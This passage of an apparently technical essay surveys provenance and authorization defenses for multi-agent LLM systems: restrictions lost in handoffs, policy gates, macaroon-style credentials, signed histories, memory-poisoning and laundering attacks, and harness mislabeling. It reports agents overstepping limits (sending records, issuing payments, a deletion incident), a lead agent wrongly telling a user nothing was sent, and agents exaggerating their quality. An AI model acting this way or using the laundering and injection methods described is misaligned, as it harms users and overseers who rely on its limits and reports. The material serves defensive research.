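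The cause is harder to identify because depth, the number of agents, handoffs and tool calls all rose together. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, a task took 19 tool calls in the one-level hierarchy and 90 in the three-level one. Reserved actions made up 0.8% of those calls at one level and 1.2% at three, so most of the increase in reserved actions came from the larger number of calls. With Qwen3.7 Plus, however, the share rose from 0.4% to 2.2%. Workers in hierarchies, unlike peers, also had instructions to complete their assignment "end-to-end" and to use all relevant tools, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

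### Where the restriction went

In one run, a user wanted a child's immunization record prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The lead supervisor passed this restriction on correctly, but a supervisor below it forwarded an empty message. Two workers inferred the task but not the restriction, and both sent the record to the school. The agents in the other half of the hierarchy, which received the restriction, stopped at the draft. The lead then wrongly told the user that nothing had been sent.

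In another run, a cardiologist wanted a note drafted for signature before it went back to the referring doctor. The lead's first handoff, about 1,700 characters long, asked for a draft marked for signature but didn't say that nobody should send it yet. Three workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, published it on the patient portal and filed it in an outside records system.

Both runs used the mixed configuration, with GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead and the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano doing most of the work. The researchers measured how often restrictions disappeared by having another language model compare the user's restriction with the text of each handoff. When Sol filled every role, the agents dropped or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of multi-agent runs, yet only 0.6% of runs had an unauthorized action. The Sol workers mostly avoided such actions without being told to. In the hierarchies,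 replacing them with Nano raised the rate of unauthorized actions from 1.0% to 24.9%, an increase that a company testing only Sol would not have seen.

Lost restrictions explain only some of the violations, though. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the three-level hierarchy, 23.0% of tasks had an unauthorized action, but the judging model found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.0%. The judging model had caught 83% of such losses in a human-labeled sample, so it probably didn't miss most of them here. Gemini's agents seem to have received the restriction and violated it anyway. A gate could have stopped them, but delivering restrictions reliably would not have.

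### Checking against the source or along the chain

Xu and colleagues tested two defenses, both of which use a gate. At the start of a task, a separate model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a policy with one rule for each tool. The rule gives the tool's permitted scope and its stage, which is "now", "after approval" or "never". In the finance task, the agents may draft the batch now but may issue payments only after approval. For each tool call, the gate scores how well the call fits the scope (0 for a match, 1 for uncertain, 2 for a mismatch) and the stage (0, 1 or 2 in the order above), then takes the higher score:

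verdict = max(scope score, stage score)

A verdict of 0 allows the call, 1 asks the user, and 2 denies it.

The defense called Source stores this policy outside the agents and checks every call against it. The defense called Chain sends the policy along with the work. At each handoff, a model may narrow the policy for the next agent, and ordinary code rejects any change that would widen it. After k handoffs, the gate uses the policy Pₖ, where

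Pₖ ⊑ … ⊑ P₁ ⊑ P₀

and ⊑ means "allows no more than". This is attenuation. Across the six model configurations, the two defenses had these results:

| | No defense | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.6% to 12.5% | 0.4% to 5.2% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Required calls blocked | None | 0.4% to 3.5% | 7.1% to 54.5% |
| Change in tasks completed, in percentage points | None | From +1.1 to −4.5 | From −5.0 to −36.3 |
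| Extra tokens | None | 6.6% to 19.3% | 16.2% to 42.0% |

Across all configurations combined, Source lowered completion by 1.6 points. Most of the unauthorized actions that remained under Source occurred because the test had no live user and software approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request, the rate of unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less. The rescoring lowered completion by another 5.8 points with Sol and by at most another 1.1 points in the other configurations.

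Chain blocked necessary work because of how it narrowed the policy. The narrowing model received the inherited policy, the subtask, the next agent's role and the tool descriptions, but not the user's request, so it had to predict which tools later work would need. Any limit it added by mistake was permanent, because later agents could add limits but not remove them. When branches of the hierarchy merged, Chain kept the limits from all of them. If each handoff had a 10% chance of wrongly disabling a tool, the probability that the tool would still be available after three handoffs would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

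These results count against Chain but not against carried provenance in general. The gate's verdict depends only on the call and the policy, so if every agent had passed the policy on unchanged, Pₖ would have equaled P₀ and Chain's gate would have applied the same rules as Source's. The researchers tested neither an unchanged policy nor a narrowing model that could read the user's request. Chain's rule for merging branches is also stricter than necessary. It keeps every limit, which corresponds to multiplication in a semiring, but when authority can reach an agent through either of two delegations, the delegations are alternatives and should be added. Adding the branches would still allow nothing beyond P₀, because each branch is already within it.

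Source also had an advantage that a company might not have. Each run contained one user request, so it was always clear which policy the gate should apply. Suppose a payment subagent is working on two requests, one to prepare the month's payments and one to pay the print shop. To check a transfer, the gate must identify the request it belongs to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that standard logs can't identify the request, even if they show which step caused which, because moving an action from one delegation to another leaves the log unchanged. Software therefore has to record the delegation when the action happens. A provenance token could do this. The token u for the user's request would pass unchanged through every handoff, and the gate would use it to find the original request and its restrictions.

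### A restriction leaves no trace when it disappears

An agent that forgets a permission can do less, but one that forgets a restriction, such as "do not pay before I approve", can do more. Provenance polynomials handle only forgotten permissions well.

Whether or not the coordinating agent (c) passes on the restriction in the user's message (u), its order to the payment subagent has the label u·c, because the order came from that message. The polynomial records only what the agent used, so it doesn't show whether the agent dropped the restriction.

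Giving the restriction its own token r doesn't solve the problem. Omitting the restriction would change the order's label from u·r·c to u·c. Multiplication in the four-level semiring takes the minimum, so removing r can never lower the order's level and may raise it.

One remedy is to turn the restriction into a requirement for the payment. Let a be the token for the user's approval, which is None until the user approves. The policy for payments is then u·a. An agent that has lost the restriction still has no approval to present, so the gate refuses the payment. MasDrift's "after approval" stage works this way. The method requires the gate to refuse by default, because a missing rule would otherwise count as permission. When a rule is missing from a MasDrift policy, the software adds one that requires the user's confirmation.

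Exceptions are harder to rewrite as requirements. If the user says "pay everyone except suppliers we are in dispute with", the equivalent requirement is proof that a supplier is not in dispute. A company is likely to have a list of disputes but may have no list of suppliers it is not in dispute with.

### Semirings with subtraction

To handle exceptions in queries, database researchers have added a limited form of subtraction to semirings, which they call monus and write as ⊖. It relies on an order in which a ≤ b if adding something to a gives b. The result a ⊖ b is the smallest value that, added to b, gives at least a. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) states this as a law:

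a ⊖ b ≤ z if and only if a ≤ b + z

At most one operation can satisfy this law in a given semiring, and a semiring that has one is called an m-semiring. For counts, 5 ⊖ 3 = 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 = 0. For true and false, a ⊖ b means "a and not b". *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) uses this operation for queries that keep the rows of one table that are not in another. If a row is in both tables, its new label is its label in the first ⊖ its label in the second.

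In the four-level semiring, addition is the maximum, so a ⊖ b is None if a ≤ b, and a otherwise. This gives restrictions an authority of their own:

| Who restricts a payment that the user ordered | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user | User ⊖ User | None, so the gate refuses |
| A stranger's email | User ⊖ Outside | User, so the payment can go ahead |
| The company's blocked list | User ⊖ Tool | User, so the payment can go ahead |

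The first two results seem right, but the third does not, because a company would want its blocked list to stop a payment no matter who ordered it. *Determination Provenance* (2026) uses the expression 1 ⊖ b to cancel a result if anything supports a forbidden condition b. This works for counts and for true/false values, but not for the four levels, where 1 is User and 1 ⊖ b is the calculation in the table's last row. The company would first have to reduce the blocked list to a yes or no.

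Subtraction also gives up some of what made the algebra useful. One loss concerns query plans, which no longer always agree. *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* (2025) notes that earlier researchers criticized monus because certain identities between joins and differences fail in some m-semirings. The four levels are an example. Suppose the account number comes from the supplier records (a = Tool), the permission from the user (b = User), and a restriction from the company's records (c = Tool). Then

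a·(b ⊖ c) = min(Tool, User) = Tool

a·b ⊖ a·c = Tool ⊖ Tool = None

A gate that requires Tool would allow the payment under the first plan and refuse it under the second.

The other loss is the ability to record polynomials first and choose values later. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) point out in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* that the provenance polynomials have a monus but lose their universality. For two different tokens, x ⊖ y = x, because the polynomials x and y have no term in common. If a company later sets both tokens to User, the result should be None, because User ⊖ User is None. But the recorded label is just x, without the restriction, so it evaluates to User. Sen and colleagues avoid this by storing each subtraction as a step and carrying it out only when someone supplies the values.

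In a 2017 talk, Tannen listed m-semirings and several alternatives, then wrote that it was "still not clear how to track negative information". He listed another treatment of negation, based on logical duality, as ongoing work. He wanted to track negative information partly to explain why a result is missing. A company using agents will need a similar explanation when a gate refuses a payment, because it will want to know which missing approval would release it.

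Subtraction only helps if the restriction reaches the gate. Software can't subtract a token that an agent left out three handoffs earlier, but it can follow the token u back to the user's message, where the restriction is still written down. Source recovered restrictions in roughly this way, without any algebra for negation.

### Credentials that carry their restrictions

A credential can also be designed to stop working if someone removes one of its restrictions. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short value that anyone with the key can compute from a text, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the MAC.

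Suppose the company's bank has a secret key k and issues a credential for transfers. The coordinating agent then adds two restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on:

σ₀ = MAC(k, "transfer from the company's account")

σ₁ = MAC(σ₀, "only to the print shop's account on file")

σ₂ = MAC(σ₁, "at most €4,000")

Each code is the key for computing the next. The payment subagent receives the three texts and σ₂, but not σ₀ or σ₁. It can add another caveat by using σ₂ as the key. To remove the €4,000 limit, it would have to present σ₁, which it can't compute from σ₂. The bank repeats the calculation from k, compares the final code with the one it received, and checks that the transfer meets every caveat. An agent that loses a caveat therefore loses all the authority in the credential, whereas omitting a restriction from a summary removes only the restriction.

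*DelegateGuard*, from October 2026, adapts attenuation to language-model agents. Its software keeps a table of grants, each of which has seven parts:

G = ⟨holder, purpose, labels, operations, destinations, depth, revoked⟩

The labels are the kinds of data the holder may move, and the depth limits further delegation. When an agent delegates, the new grant's purpose must fall within the old one, its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the old ones, and its depth must be smaller. The gate allows an action only if it fits the grant and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it. A subagent that resumes after the user has canceled the task can no longer act, even with a tool it was previously allowed to use.

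The evaluation used five office workflows and 45 attacks. One small open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and another did in 44, and the gate blocked all of these actions. In a longer test in which agents exchanged messages and could revise a refused plan, attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 cases without the gate and in 9 with it. All 45 legitimate tasks still succeeded, so attenuation need not block useful work the way Chain did. But these workflows came from templates, so the designers knew in advance what each subagent would need.

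All nine remaining leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The paper's Proposition 1 proves that a gate cannot prevent such leaks if it decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and the chain of grants, but ignores the content and amount of what the agent sends. A comment containing a secret can match a harmless one in everything the gate checks, so a gate that permits the harmless comment must also permit the other. A monitor that checked content and blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

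The same reasoning applies to integrity. If a grant only lets the payment subagent make transfers, the gate can't distinguish the print shop's old account from the fraudster's. The grant has to name the account, or the gate has to check where the account number came from.

Attenuation also can't correct an original grant that was too broad. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to the original grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the gate worked exactly as before. Most of the other mistakes they tested either had no effect or blocked legitimate work.

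### The Codex deletions

In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Matt Shumer, an investor, lost most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task. According to Shumer, a subagent assigned to review the work misread $HOME, the setting that holds the home directory's location, and ran a command that deleted the directory.

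Xu and colleagues present this as a real example of the failure that MasDrift measures, but OpenAI's explanation suggests a different cause. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the team had looked into a handful of reports. They found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

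The agent had permission to delete anything and made an error. The statement mentions no restriction that got lost between agents. Attenuation works well against this kind of failure. If the subagent's permission had covered only the project folder, the operating system would have refused the command no matter how the model misread $HOME.

### Overstepping without any handoff

A single agent can exceed its authority too. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in November on 648 tasks, each with a legitimate way to finish and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. In one task, an agent has to write a follow-up email. The contact record it was given is enough, but some agents also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

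The most capable models took at least one unauthorized step in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped least, in 2.9% of runs, but completed only 27% of the tasks. Overstepping was seldom necessary, since 86% of the tasks analyzed had at least one run that finished the job without it. Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor reduced one Qwen model's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%. But the success rate among its runs without unauthorized steps fell from 94% to 23%.

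These rates are far above the 1% or less that MasDrift found for single agents, but the two benchmarks measure different things. Cao and colleagues designed theirs as a stress test and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped. MasDrift's users also say what they are reserving, while many of the limits in Cao and colleagues' benchmark come from professional norms that the request doesn't state. A handoff can't lose a restriction the user never wrote, and a label on the user's message can't supply it, so the gate would have to take such limits from the company's own policy.

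### Claims passed through five agents

The content of a message changes along a chain as well. In another November study, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, five agents in a row each summarized a claim for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset, and the evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. The study compared plain text with structured records of each claim's source, evidence and history. It used five small open models, either one model at all five stages or all five in a fixed order. A classifier judged whether the meaning had survived:

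| Pipeline | Same meaning after stage 1 | Same meaning after stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain text | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| One model, with records | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Five models, plain text | 93.5% | 31.3% |
| Five models, with records | 100.0% | 95.7% |

The records made a large difference, but the study doesn't show which part of them mattered. With one model, much of the gap was already there after the first stage, before any history had built up. An agent that receives a claim in a separate field may simply copy it, while an agent asked to summarize plain text will reword it. So the invoice's account number is probably safer in a separate field than inside a sentence.

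The agents were less reliable with the records themselves. In the mixed pipeline, 99.9% of the final outputs had a correct record, but the scoring compared each agent's output only with what that agent had received. At the fourth stage, 64.6% passed, so at most 64.6% of the records can have survived every stage. For the single-model pipelines, multiplying the five stages' pass rates gives about 60%, if errors at different stages are independent. The scoring software already had the correct source and evidence for each stage, so it could have attached them to the next message instead of having a language model copy them.

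## Forged labels and laundered origins

The agents in those experiments damaged their records by accident, but a fraudster would do it on purpose, to make the print shop's new account number seem to come from a more trusted source than an email. Laundering is any step that makes content appear to have a more trusted origin than it has. It can happen in three ways. Someone can give the content a false label from the start, or change the text while keeping its original label. An agent can also lose the true label by restating the content, because the new text then counts as the agent's own.

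The standard protection against forgery is a digital signature. The sender computes a short value from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails, and only the holder of the private key can produce a new valid signature. How much this helps depends on the threat:

| Threat | In the invoice case | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
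|---|---|---|---|
| False label | The company's software files the email as a message from the user | The software attached that label | Whether the label was true |
| Altered content | Someone changes the account number in a supplier record on its way to the payment subagent | Nothing has changed since signing, if the signature covers label and content together | Whether the record was right in the first place |
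| Rewriting | The email subagent reports the new account in its own words | The subagent wrote the report | What the subagent had read, and whether the report is faithful |

Signatures therefore work well against altered content but do little about false labels and rewriting. To protect against alteration, a signature has to cover the label and the text together. Otherwise someone could move a genuine label from one item to another.

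### Signed histories

In *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (2009), Hasan, Sion and Winslett designed signed histories for files, database rows and other documents. Everyone who changes a document adds an entry with their identity, the change, and a hash of the new contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The person then signs the entry together with the previous entry's signature, which links the entries into a chain.

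Suppose the email, the summary and the payment order are successive versions of one document. With some fields left out, and | for joining two values end to end, the chain is:

C₁ = Sign_mail-server(hash(email))

C₂ = Sign_email-subagent(hash(summary) | C₁)

C₃ = Sign_coordinating-agent(hash(order) | C₂)

If someone changes the account number in the stored summary, the summary's hash no longer matches and the check of C₂ fails. If someone deletes the summary's entry, the check of C₃ fails, because the coordinating agent computed C₃ from C₂. Repairing the chain would require the coordinating agent's private key.

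The chain is weaker at its end, where the document's latest holder can drop the entries between its own and an earlier accomplice's, then present the shorter chain as complete. Hasan and colleagues accept that technical means alone can't prevent this. But once an honest party has signed a later entry, the accomplices can no longer remove the entries between their own.

The signatures also don't show that each version follows properly from the one before. An auditor can check this for ordinary edits by undoing them one at a time and comparing each result with the recorded hash. A summary's entry could store the whole email as the text it replaced, but undoing that step would only show that the email came first. The payment subagent could verify all three signatures and still not know whether the summary gave the right account number.

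A rewritten document doesn't carry the original's provenance chain. Hasan and colleagues point out that anyone who can read a document can memorize it and reproduce it later without its history, so they tracked only changes, not reads. *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance*, the 2009 journal version of their paper, reports an overhead of 12% to 16% for tracking reads as well, but someone who reads a document through an unmonitored route would still leave no record.

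They argued that this seldom matters in practice, because an item with no history looks suspicious. A pharmacy, for example, won't accept drugs that arrive without one. But a language model constantly reproduces what it has read, and its text doesn't look suspicious because it has a short, clean history that begins with the agent.

### Authenticated prompts and context

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, bring signed histories to agents. Their authenticated prompt has the form

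P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

where σ is the agent's signature over the other fields. When an agent derives a new prompt from an old one, the new prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent and of the root, which is the user's original request. Its policy can only be narrower than its parent's. An instruction hidden in a document has no valid signature, so it can't pass as a prompt by itself.

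A hash chain protects the agent's history, or context. After each step, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ | σ | result)

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ is the signature on the request that caused the step, and the result is what came back. If someone inserts a line into the history saying that the user is an administrator, the hash for that step no longer matches. The software also numbers the steps, so that nobody can reuse an old signed request.

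Suppose the coordinating agent actually searches the inbox and finds the fraudster's email. The chain correctly records that the search returned it. The agent believes the email, derives an order to pay the new account from the user's genuine request, and signs it. If the policy permits payments, every check succeeds. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". They offer an optional model that scores how far a prompt has drifted from the root request, but an order to pay the print shop differs little from that request.

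The paper reports that the system detected every attack in six categories. It describes one representative attack for each category and defers the full details of the evaluation, so this result is weaker evidence than the proofs that permissions can only narrow. Those proofs depend on a trusted registry of agents and their keys.

### Laundering through memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, which gives an attacker time as well as a hiding place. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three ways to launder untrusted content through such notes:

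- **Self-summarization:** The agent paraphrases untrusted text into its own note. The wording looks harmless, and the link to the source disappears.
- **Trusted-tool echo:** A trusted tool returns text that an attacker controls, like the transaction descriptions at Bunq.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** The attacker plants several items that agree, such as three emails from different addresses that all give the new account.

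Louck defines a defense D as a rule that gives every memory item a label, in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. The defense is malleable if there is an item x and a series of laundering steps τ for which

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Laundering has therefore raised the item's authority without any trusted party's consent. The defense is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every item x and every such series τ.

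The four-level semiring passes this test as long as the tokens stay attached. Three agreeing emails stay at Outside, as before, and when a trusted tool repeats an email, its output gets the level min(Tool, Outside) = Outside. Self-summarization is the most dangerous of the three because it can remove the email's token before the level is computed.

In Louck's own defense, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the language model records each item's origin when the agent stores it. The monitor determines the origin from the channel the item arrived on and ignores any claims in the text. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support actions, the agent's own notes may only inform answers, and items from untrusted sources have no authority to act. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. Because the monitor can't see inside a tool, it again applies the cautious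 rule and gives the tool's output the trust level of its least trusted input, which risks over-labelling.

### Three theorems about a small model

Louck used TLA+, a language for specifying a system as states and steps, to model storing, retrieving and acting. A program called TLC then examined every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of k = 2 trusted sources. Its security condition allows an item of untrusted origin to authorize a consequential action only if at least k independent trusted sources confirm it or the user freshly approves the action.

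Three theorems follow for this model:

- **T1:** A gate that decides by an item's content, or by links to its sources that can be worked out from the content, is malleable and can violate the security condition. TLC found a violation in three steps: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, and act on it.
- **T2:** If the monitor doesn't record origins when the agent stores items, the condition can fail. Recording them is therefore necessary within the model.
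- **T3:** A gate that ties authority to origin, and raises it only through k independent trusted sources or a fresh approval, is non-malleable. It satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

T1 must be limited to gates that allow some useful actions, since a gate that refuses everything also fits the description and nobody can launder anything past it. The theorem holds for gates that allow some actions because a laundered note can read exactly like an honest one, and a gate that checks only the words has to treat the two alike.

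The model has three memory slots, far fewer than a real agent has. To extend the result to larger memories, Louck found a condition that holds at the start and had TLC confirm that no single step can break it. Louck also explains, in a separate argument by hand, why the number of slots and sessions doesn't matter. There is no complete machine-checked proof that covers every memory size.

The size of the model seems to me a lesser worry than what it takes for granted.

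In the model, paraphrasing changes an item's content and links but never its recorded origin, and the test for whether to act is the security condition itself. T3 therefore shows that the rule is consistent, but not that real software can keep track of an origin while a language model rewrites the text.

### Two independent sources or a fresh approval

When an agent proposes a payment, Louck's gate checks whether any untrusted items in the retrieved memory support the critical value, such as the account number. If none do, it allows the payment. Otherwise, it requires either two independent trusted sources that confirm the number or the user's approval of this exact payment. The approval is tied to the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a one-time code. It works only once and becomes void if the account number changes.

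Sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream source. An accounting system that copies the supplier records every night doesn't count as a second source.

Louck tested this with three models by letting an attacker take over trusted sources:

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Successful attacks |
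|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% |
| Two in the same domain, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two in the same domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% |

The threshold plays the same part as the authority cut, since it sets how many independent parties an attacker has to compromise.

Taken literally, the rule has the odd effect that extra support for a value can make the gate stricter. If the print shop's old account number appears only in the supplier records, the gate allows the payment based on that one source. If a legitimate email repeats the number, the gate requires a second trusted source because some of the support is now untrusted. In the four-level semiring, the email could not lower the number's trust level, because max(Tool, Outside) = Tool. The rule also does not protect against a false number planted directly in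 the supplier records, unless an untrusted item happens to support the same number.

### The benchmark

Louck tested five defenses on eight models from six companies, with scenarios from 12 fields such as finance, travel and healthcare. The percentages below are averages over the models:

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
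|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content's trustworthiness | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Following links to sources | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defense, so two of the earlier defenses made no difference. But Louck wrote these versions of the defenses. The information-flow version treats stored memory as clean and approves whatever the agent retrieves from it, so it could only match the undefended agent. That result shows the danger of trusting memory, but it doesn't test FIDES or CaMeL. Labeling everything from memory as untrusted would give a different result.

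The defense that follows links stopped manufactured corroboration but accepted any item whose links were missing. In a smaller test with three models, Louck made it reject such items. The success rate of self-summarization attacks fell from 78% to 0%, but 74% of tool-echo attacks still succeeded, and the defense now blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history. Using a language model to judge each item's content did no better. Its strictest setting blocked everything, and the strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of laundered attacks.

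TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts in each laundering channel, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2%. It also stopped every attack when Louck ran it with Mem0, a commercially used memory system, and when agents worked over several turns. These results are good evidence that the gate works when the recorded origins are correct.

The 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only those that two trusted sources had confirmed. The gate asked the user about the others. Louck did not measure how often a company has two independent sources for something as ordinary as an account number. If a company seldom does, the gate would have to ask the user almost every time.

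The gate also depends on identifying which stored item supplied the account number. In the main benchmark, each item came with its correct origin. A supporting study instead identified the source by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. An agent could also assemble a number from fragments in several notes, and Louck leaves tracking such values to future work.

### Non-malleable information flow

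Louck took the idea of non-malleability from *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017), by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, who borrowed the word from cryptography. A malleable encryption scheme lets someone turn one encrypted message into another that encrypts a related value.

Real programs need exceptions to noninterference. Declassification makes secret data public, and endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted. Cecchetti and colleagues ask how a program can allow both without letting an attacker exploit them.

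One example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice sends her bid to a trusted auctioneer, who passes it to Bob in a form he can't read. Bob's software can still use it to construct a bid equal to Alice's plus one. The auctioneer endorses both bids and reveals them, and Bob wins. Earlier systems allowed this because they didn't limit how secret the endorsed data could be.

The remedy combines robust declassification and transparent endorsement. The first prevents an attacker from influencing which secrets the program reveals. The second allows the program to endorse only information whose author could have read it. Bob couldn't read Alice's bid, so the auctioneer may not endorse a bid from him that might depend on it.

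Both rules compare four runs of a program, using two secrets, s₁ and s₂, and two attacker inputs, a₁ and a₂. Let t(s, a) be the record of a run. Leaving aside inputs that reveal less than they could through the attacker's poor choice, robust declassification requires that

if t(s₁, a₁) and t(s₂, a₁) look the same to the public, so do t(s₁, a₂) and t(s₂, a₂)

If one attack can't distinguish the secrets, no other attack can. Transparent endorsement swaps the roles of secrets and attacks, and compares the trusted parts of the records instead of the public parts. The full definition also covers programs that use both kinds of exception.

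Suppose the company in the invoice example accepts a change of bank only if the supplier quotes the last four digits of the old account. The fraudster doesn't know the digits and leaves them out, but the email subagent can read the supplier records and fills them in when it summarizes the email. The summary then passes the check. Transparent endorsement forbids this, because the company would be endorsing information that the email's author couldn't have read.

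Louck uses the term more loosely, to mean that only a trusted party can raise an item's trust and that untrusted data can't be evidence of its own trustworthiness. TMA-NM's labels rank trust but not secrecy, so they can't express the original condition, and the monitor would catch the added digits only by treating the whole summary as untrusted.

### A firewall for memory

A month after Louck's paper, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* presented a memory firewall with a similar aim. The firewall limits each claim to the authority of its least trusted source. Only a recorded event, such as the user confirming the same action on the same target, can raise that limit. Agreement between two databases is not enough, which makes the firewall stricter than TMA-NM.

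The firewall sorts tool calls by risk. An agent may search or read based on external content. Following a saved workflow requires the user's own history, and payments, emails, deletions and password changes require the user's confirmation.

Counting successful attacks can be misleading. In one experiment, where Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote the memories, only 8.3% of attacks on one set of tasks succeeded. But in 99% of cases the model had rewritten external content to look like the user's history or an established procedure, and these laundered notes stayed in memory even when the attack failed.

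Writing the source into the note itself didn't help much either. In tests on synthetic tasks, 97% to 100% of attacks succeeded when the notes included their sources but no gate checked them. The complete firewall stopped all the attacks.

The researchers also damaged the firewall's own records:

| Damage | Unauthorized actions allowed | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
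| 20% of provenance records missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions given too low a risk | 11.2% | 100% |

The firewall treats anything without a source as untrusted, so missing records made the system less useful. False records made it less safe without disrupting legitimate work, so the problem would not have shown up in ordinary operation.

### When the agent software applies the wrong label

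Louck's guarantees assume that every channel is labeled correctly. The agent's own software may break this assumption by supplying a false label, even if no attacker forges one. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. When a main agent delegates a task, the harness typically gives the text to the subagent as a user message, although the main agent wrote it. If the main agent took the task from a file or a web page, a stranger's words reach the subagent labeled as the user's.

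Saved goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect. Text can gain even more authority if the main agent writes it into a custom subagent's standing instructions, which the harness loads at the level of a system message.

Here the tag itself is wrong, unlike in role confusion, where the model mistakes the source of a text despite its tags. In one test, a model refused a harmful request that it had read in a file, but a subagent running the same model carried it out when the harness presented it as a user message. In another, a separate reviewing model rated the action as high-risk but allowed it because the record seemed to show that the user had approved it. He and colleagues achieved all 13 of their attack objectives on all six coding harnesses they tested when the agents had unrestricted access, and again on all three harnesses that offered automatic review.

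The paper ranks messages in the order tool < user < system. If P(c) is the level at which content c first entered the system, and P′(c) is the level the harness gives it later, a safe handoff requires

P′(c) ≤ P(c)

A monitor that checked only the channel into each subagent would break this rule, because delegated tasks arrive on the user channel. A signature wouldn't reveal the error, since the harness is the legitimate sender of the message. The software has to keep the original token with the content through every handoff.

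### Labels from other companies' agents

Neither Louck nor the firewall's developers cover authority that passes between agents. Louck excludes memory shared between agents and suggests a federation of origin authorities as a next step. If one company runs all its agents on one platform, a single monitor could keep all the labels. But if the print shop's agent sends the invoice, the labels on it come from a monitor the company doesn't control. A signature can show which monitor wrote the labels and that nobody has changed them since, but the company still has to decide how far to trust that monitor's labels.

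Choosing agents by how reliable they say they are may work worse than choosing at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) reports a simulation in which each task went to the agent with the highest declared quality. Three of the ten agents exaggerated their quality enough to outrank all the honest ones, so they received every task. The average quality of the work was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 when the system chose agents at random and 0.95 when it chose them by their true quality.

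Choosing agents by declared quality was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 simulated settings, depending on how many agents exaggerated and by how much. Prakash also ran ten tasks with three versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of which was restricted to very short answers but declared the highest quality. Choosing by declared quality led to work rated 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing by true quality both led to 9.30. This small test therefore shows some harm from false claims but no benefit from true ones.

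Prakash proposes labeling each quality score with its source: the agent itself, the system's own observations, a named third party or an outside benchmark. These labels record the provenance of claims about agents, and the same limits apply. A signed score of 0.95 from the agent itself proves only that the agent claimed it, and Prakash notes that no infrastructure yet exists for issuing and checking third-party scores. Even a verified score for reading invoices would not show that the agent has the right to change the account they are paid into.

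## What provenance costs to compute, store and use

Provenance labels take up storage, and software spends time computing and checking them. If a model has to read the labels, they add text to its context, which someone pays for at every call. Labels that are too cautious also block useful work. Reducing one of these burdens doesn't always reduce the others. For example, a single trust level for a whole conversation takes almost no space, but it can stop a correct payment.

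### The size of a label

Suppose the company pays ten suppliers in one batch. Each supplier's account number appears in an email (tokens a₁ to a₁₀) and in a company record (b₁ to b₁₀), and either source is enough. The bank accepts only a complete batch, so the order needs all ten numbers. Its label is

(a₁ + b₁)·(a₂ + b₂)· … ·(a₁₀ + b₁₀)

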